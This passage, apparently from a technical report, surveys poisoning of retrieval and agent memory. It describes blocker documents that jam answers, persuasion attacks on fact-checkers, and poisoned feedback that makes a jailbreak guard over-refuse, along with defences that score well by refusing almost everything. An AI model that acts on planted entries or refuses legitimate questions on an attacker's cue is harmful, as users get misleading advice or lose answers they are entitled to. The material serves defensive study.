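| Blocker document, which makes the system refuse | Missed | A refusal contains no claim about the subject |

### Output that makes no checkable claim

The check misses backdoors that make the model output gibberish or switch languages, but this matters little because users notice both at once and simple programs can detect them. Unsafe code is more serious. The model may describe a program accurately even if the program lets an intruder in, so the operator needs security tests and a reviewer. Harmful instructions can also pass the check, since a chemistry textbook might well support them, so the operator needs a safety filter too.

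The operator can require separate authorization for each tool call, whatever the reply states. A rule that lets an agent send credentials only to approved addresses would block the hidden upload in *SilentCall*, even if nobody knew about the backdoor. Such rules don't help when the attacker's aim is within the agent's permissions. If the agent may choose between suppliers, a poisoned memory can steer it to the attacker's company without causing any forbidden action.

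### Preferences that only the user can confirm

Suppose an agent's memory contains an entry stating that the user prefers a certain airline. No register can confirm this, so the check returns "insufficient". An agent that abstained on every such entry would lose the user's real preferences, which are a large part of what memory is meant to store. But if the operator exempts preferences from the check, attackers can present their instructions as preferences. Dash and colleagues list this framing as a form of explicit command insertion.

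The operator can instead treat the user's messages as trusted evidence. The entry has support if the user once asked for that airline, and otherwise the agent can ask the user. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found would defeat a simple version of this rule, because they put a company's text into the user's message. The operator therefore has to log what the user typed separately from what a link filled in.

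A plain "yes" is also weak confirmation, since conditional command insertion is triggered by one. In a safer design, separate code shows the user the exact entry and its source, and saves it only if the user approves. Users may stop reading these requests if there are too many, so it makes sense to ask only about preferences that affect money, privacy or recommendations.

A confident tone is poor evidence that an entry is genuine. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that a system that infers trust from the text gives high trust to a confident-sounding injection. The paper's alternative is to score each entry's content and provenance separately and use the lower score. An entry that scores 0.9 for content but 0.2 for provenance gets 0.2, and entries derived from it can score no higher. This reduces the influence of invented preferences but cannot show whether a given preference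 is real.

### True sentences in a misleading answer

Suppose a parent asks an assistant about a child's car seat, and the assistant's memory has been poisoned to favour the manufacturer. The assistant replies that the seat is light, fits most cars and costs less than its rivals. All of this is true, but the assistant leaves out that the manufacturer has recalled the seat because of a faulty buckle. A check that tests each claim in the answer will approve it, because it doesn't test for omissions.

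For some questions, the operator can also check for omissions. They list the points an answer must cover, such as recalls and safety ratings for a car seat or interactions for a drug. The checker then looks up each point in the trusted evidence and flags anything important the answer leaves out. This is much harder for open questions, where someone has to decide which facts matter.

A system could also answer twice, once with its memory and once without. If the recommendation changes, the system can show the user which entry changed it. Genuine preferences would also change recommendations, so the user would still have to judge the entry. Poisoning experiments have focused on false answers and harmful actions, so there is little evidence of how well either remedy would work.

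### Misleading the verifier

An attacker may also get a verifier to give the wrong verdict on a claim that the evidence could settle. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) describes attacks on the claim, the evidence or both. Rewording a claim can worsen both the evidence a system retrieves and its judgement, and checkers based on language models remain vulnerable. The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) cites a 2020 method that caused wrong verdicts on more than 80% of claims on average across the systems tested.

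*DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) says that attacks on the claim are more practical than attacks on the evidence, because the attacker only has to submit text. That holds for a public fact-checking service. But when a grounding check examines a model's answer, the model has written the claim, so the attacker controls its wording only indirectly. A check on memory writes is more exposed, because the agent may copy the attacker's sentence word for word.

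If the checker wrongly labels a claim "supported", the system releases a falsehood, but if it wrongly labels a claim "refuted" or "insufficient", the system blocks a true answer, which may be what the attacker wants. Restating each claim in a standard form before checking it should remove some of the attacker's wording, but it adds another model that could make a mistake.

### Abstention tested against planted text

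There is little direct evidence of how well abstention works against poisoning. The clearest test, *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026), covers three small models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Setiawan gave them the same questions with different sets of five passages. In one set, no passage contained the answer. In another, Setiawan had edited one passage to support a wrong answer, and the other four did not contain the right one. The models should have abstained in both cases.

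When told to abstain if the passages lacked enough information, the models answered at most 1% of the questions whose answers were not in the passages. With the misleading passage, they answered 41.6%. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted falsehood and only 3% were right. The models were told to judge whether there was enough information, and a planted passage appears to provide it.

Setiawan also tried two checks against the model's own knowledge. In both, the model answered again without any passages. The first check abstained if the two answers differed. The second used an entailment model and abstained if any passage contradicted the answer from memory. Both accepted the original answer if the model had no confident answer from memory.

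| Method | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with good passages | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Told to abstain if information is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% by definition |
| Told to reason about this first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Compared with the answer from memory | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Passages compared with the answer from memory | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

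(The last column gives the share of questions that a model got right under the second method, with good passages, but withheld under the method in that row.)

Both checks stopped most of the misleading answers but discarded a third to a half of the correct ones. The entailment check also failed when the model's memory contained the same wrong answer as the passage, which false-fact poisoning could cause. Neither check used a source outside the attacker's reach, so we can infer little from the results about how a check against trusted evidence would perform.

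Lee and Kim measured what happens to correct answers when a model sees both poisoned and honest passages. They gave five models ten passages per question, six of which supported the same false answer and two of which supported the right one. The table covers only questions that each model had answered correctly without poison.

| Model | Still right | Attacker's answer | Abstained | Other wrong answer |
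|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30.4% | 26.2% | 31.4% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.5% | 21.0% | 46.4% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29.1% | 26.6% | 17.3% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.9% | 26.9% | 39.0% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.7% | 22.0% | 41.0% | 15.3% |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B gave the attacker's answer almost equally often, but GPT-OSS-120B gave far more other wrong answers where Qwen abstained. Some of those wrong answers were replies that the test had cut off at a length limit. An attack success rate does not measure this difference or how many correct answers each model lost.

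When the planted passages had to compete for retrieval as usual, all five models abstained less than they had without an attack. GPT-4o-mini's abstention rate fell from 33.0% to 21.5%. The planted passages probably supplied answers to questions that the honest passages did not answer. Abstention therefore seems to help mainly when honest evidence contradicts the poison.

Karunanidhi ran the closest test for poisoned memory, and found that false memories cut accuracy from 85% to 30%. Karunanidhi had instructed the model to answer only from the retrieved memories and to abstain if they did not contain the answer. These instructions gave little protection, probably because a false memory ranked first for every question and appeared to contain the answer.

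### Defences that succeed by refusing

Researchers usually count a refusal as a failed attack, so a defence can score well by answering almost nothing. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) gives an example from a system that answers questions about building rules. With every layer of defence switched on, the attack success rate was zero, but the system answered only 20% of the poisoned questions and got 16.7% right. With only the retrieval layer on, 2.3% of attacks succeeded, but the system answered every question and got 85.7% right. Most operators would prefer the second setup, despite its higher attack success rate.

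The same thing happened with memory writes when Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tested a defence that scores each entry before storing it. The defence kept poison out of memory by rejecting all 23 entries that reached it, although only 2 came from poisoned queries.

Training a model to abstain can also lower its accuracy. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested three such models on 1,000 questions without an attack. Trust-Align 3B answered 22.7% correctly, down from 49.1% before the training, and the larger Trust-Align 7B answered 24.5% correctly, down from 57.9%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because these two models were trained to answer only from retrieved documents, while the benchmark also accepts answers from knowledge stored in a model's parameters. But much of the loss came from questions that other models answered correctly.

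### Blocker documents

An attacker can suppress an answer by planting a document that makes the system refuse to give it. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) calls this jamming and the planted text a blocker document. A restaurant owner might use one to keep bad reviews out of an AI summary, or an employee might use one to hide customer complaints. The refusal looks normal, because models often reply that they lack information or that an answer would be unsafe. Fact-checking can't expose the attack either, because the refusal contains no false statement about the subject.

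The researchers assumed that the attacker knows the question, can add one document and edit it, and can query the system repeatedly. They tested six open models on 100 questions from each of two datasets. An attack succeeded if the system stopped answering a question it had answered before. One document blocked answers to between 28% and 73% of the answerable questions, depending on the model and the setting, even though the system usually retrieved four honest passages with it. The blocking document was never retrieved for other questions, so an operator would see no general fall in quality.

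These blockers consisted of unnatural text, with an average perplexity of 291 compared with 16 for honest passages, so a filter could find them easily. Rephrasing the question cut the success rate to 16% or less. Blockers made for the small models blocked answers to at most 13% of questions on eight larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

*Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) introduced documents that trigger a model's safety rules, so that it refuses to answer a harmless question. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that this method blocked answers to 68% to 75% of questions on Llama 3 8B but at most 6% on GPT-5.2. Shafran and colleagues' method blocked 20% to 25% on GPT-5.2.

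Newer models still do not resist every such attack. Li and colleagues planted one document per question, written in natural prose, that made answering appear risky. They prepared each document on a model of their own and never queried the target. Across nine models and three datasets, the documents prevented answers to 46% to 94.5% of the questions that the models otherwise answered, with the highest rate on GPT-5.2. They attribute the documents' success across models to the similar rules that different companies train their models to follow.

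None of the defences tested was reliable. With GPT-5.2, a second check of each refusal lowered the attack's success rate on one dataset only from 76.3% to 75.9%, because the document contained a plausible reason for refusing. A fake-news classifier lowered it to 53.7% on the same dataset but hardly helped on another.

When the system refuses to answer, it may be better to try again without the suspect material. If the trusted evidence covers the question, the system can answer from that alone. The public writes reviews and complaints, so questions about them have no trusted source to fall back on. For these questions, the system could leave out one retrieved passage at a time and see whether an answer appears. RobustRAG might achieve the same result by answering separately from each passage or group of passages, since one blocker document could cause a refusal only in its own group. There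 is no direct evidence that either approach works against these newer documents.

An attacker can also use a working grounding check to cause a refusal. If a planted account number conflicts with the supplier register, the agent correctly withholds the payment, but the supplier remains unpaid until someone resolves the conflict. Karunanidhi points out that provenance rules carry a similar risk, because anyone who can route genuine information through an untrusted channel may make that information impossible to retrieve.

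### Poisoning a guard so that it refuses

Attackers may also target the system that decides whether to refuse. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that blocks jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety rules. The guard learns from feedback and remembers when to block a request and when to allow a similar but harmless one. It shows what can happen when a system learns which requests to refuse from data that an attacker can influence, although it does not check facts.

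After the guard had learned from clean examples, the researchers added poisoned feedback that labelled safe requests as unsafe. When 10% of the feedback was poisoned, wrongful refusals stayed at 10.8%. At 20%, they rose to 15.4%. The published percentages fit a test of 240 requests, with refusals rising from 26 to 37, so chance may explain part of the increase. The guard retrieved poisoned entries for only 7.5% of requests, and a relevance filter removed about a third of those.

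An attacker who could write directly to the guard's memory did more damage, raising wrongful refusals to 32.1% at the same level of poisoning. Giving unvetted entries one-tenth of the normal weight in retrieval lowered the rate to 10.8%. This supports using provenance, although the fix depends on labelling the entries correctly.

The opposite attack, which labelled harmful requests as safe, hardly worked. The share of harmful requests that got through rose from 2.1% to at most 2.5%, even when the attacker had direct access to the memory. This guard was therefore easier to manipulate into refusing requests than into permitting them. A grounding check that learned from user feedback might have the same weakness, but the experiment did not test one.

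### When a missing answer does more harm

A missing answer usually does less harm than a false one if the user notices the gap and can look elsewhere. An employee who can't get a supplier's account number from the agent can call the finance department, but one who gets a wrong number might not notice until after sending the money.

Urgency can reverse this, because the threshold for answering falls when abstaining does harm. If abstaining does as much harm as a wrong answer, the threshold is zero. Someone whose carbon monoxide alarm is sounding needs advice at once, so the system should give its best answer and state any uncertainty.

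A refusal can also mislead. Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord has been fined, and a blocker document makes the system reply that it has no information. The tenant may conclude that the landlord has a clean record, the same result as planting a false claim. The system should therefore distinguish between searching the full register and finding no fines, and being unable to complete the search.

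An operator who tracked only average coverage would miss an attack this narrow. If a shop's assistant answers 10,000 questions a day and 20 are about a faulty product, blocking all 20 answers lowers coverage by only 0.2 percentage points. An operator who tracked refusals by subject would see the refusal rate for that product rise to 100%.
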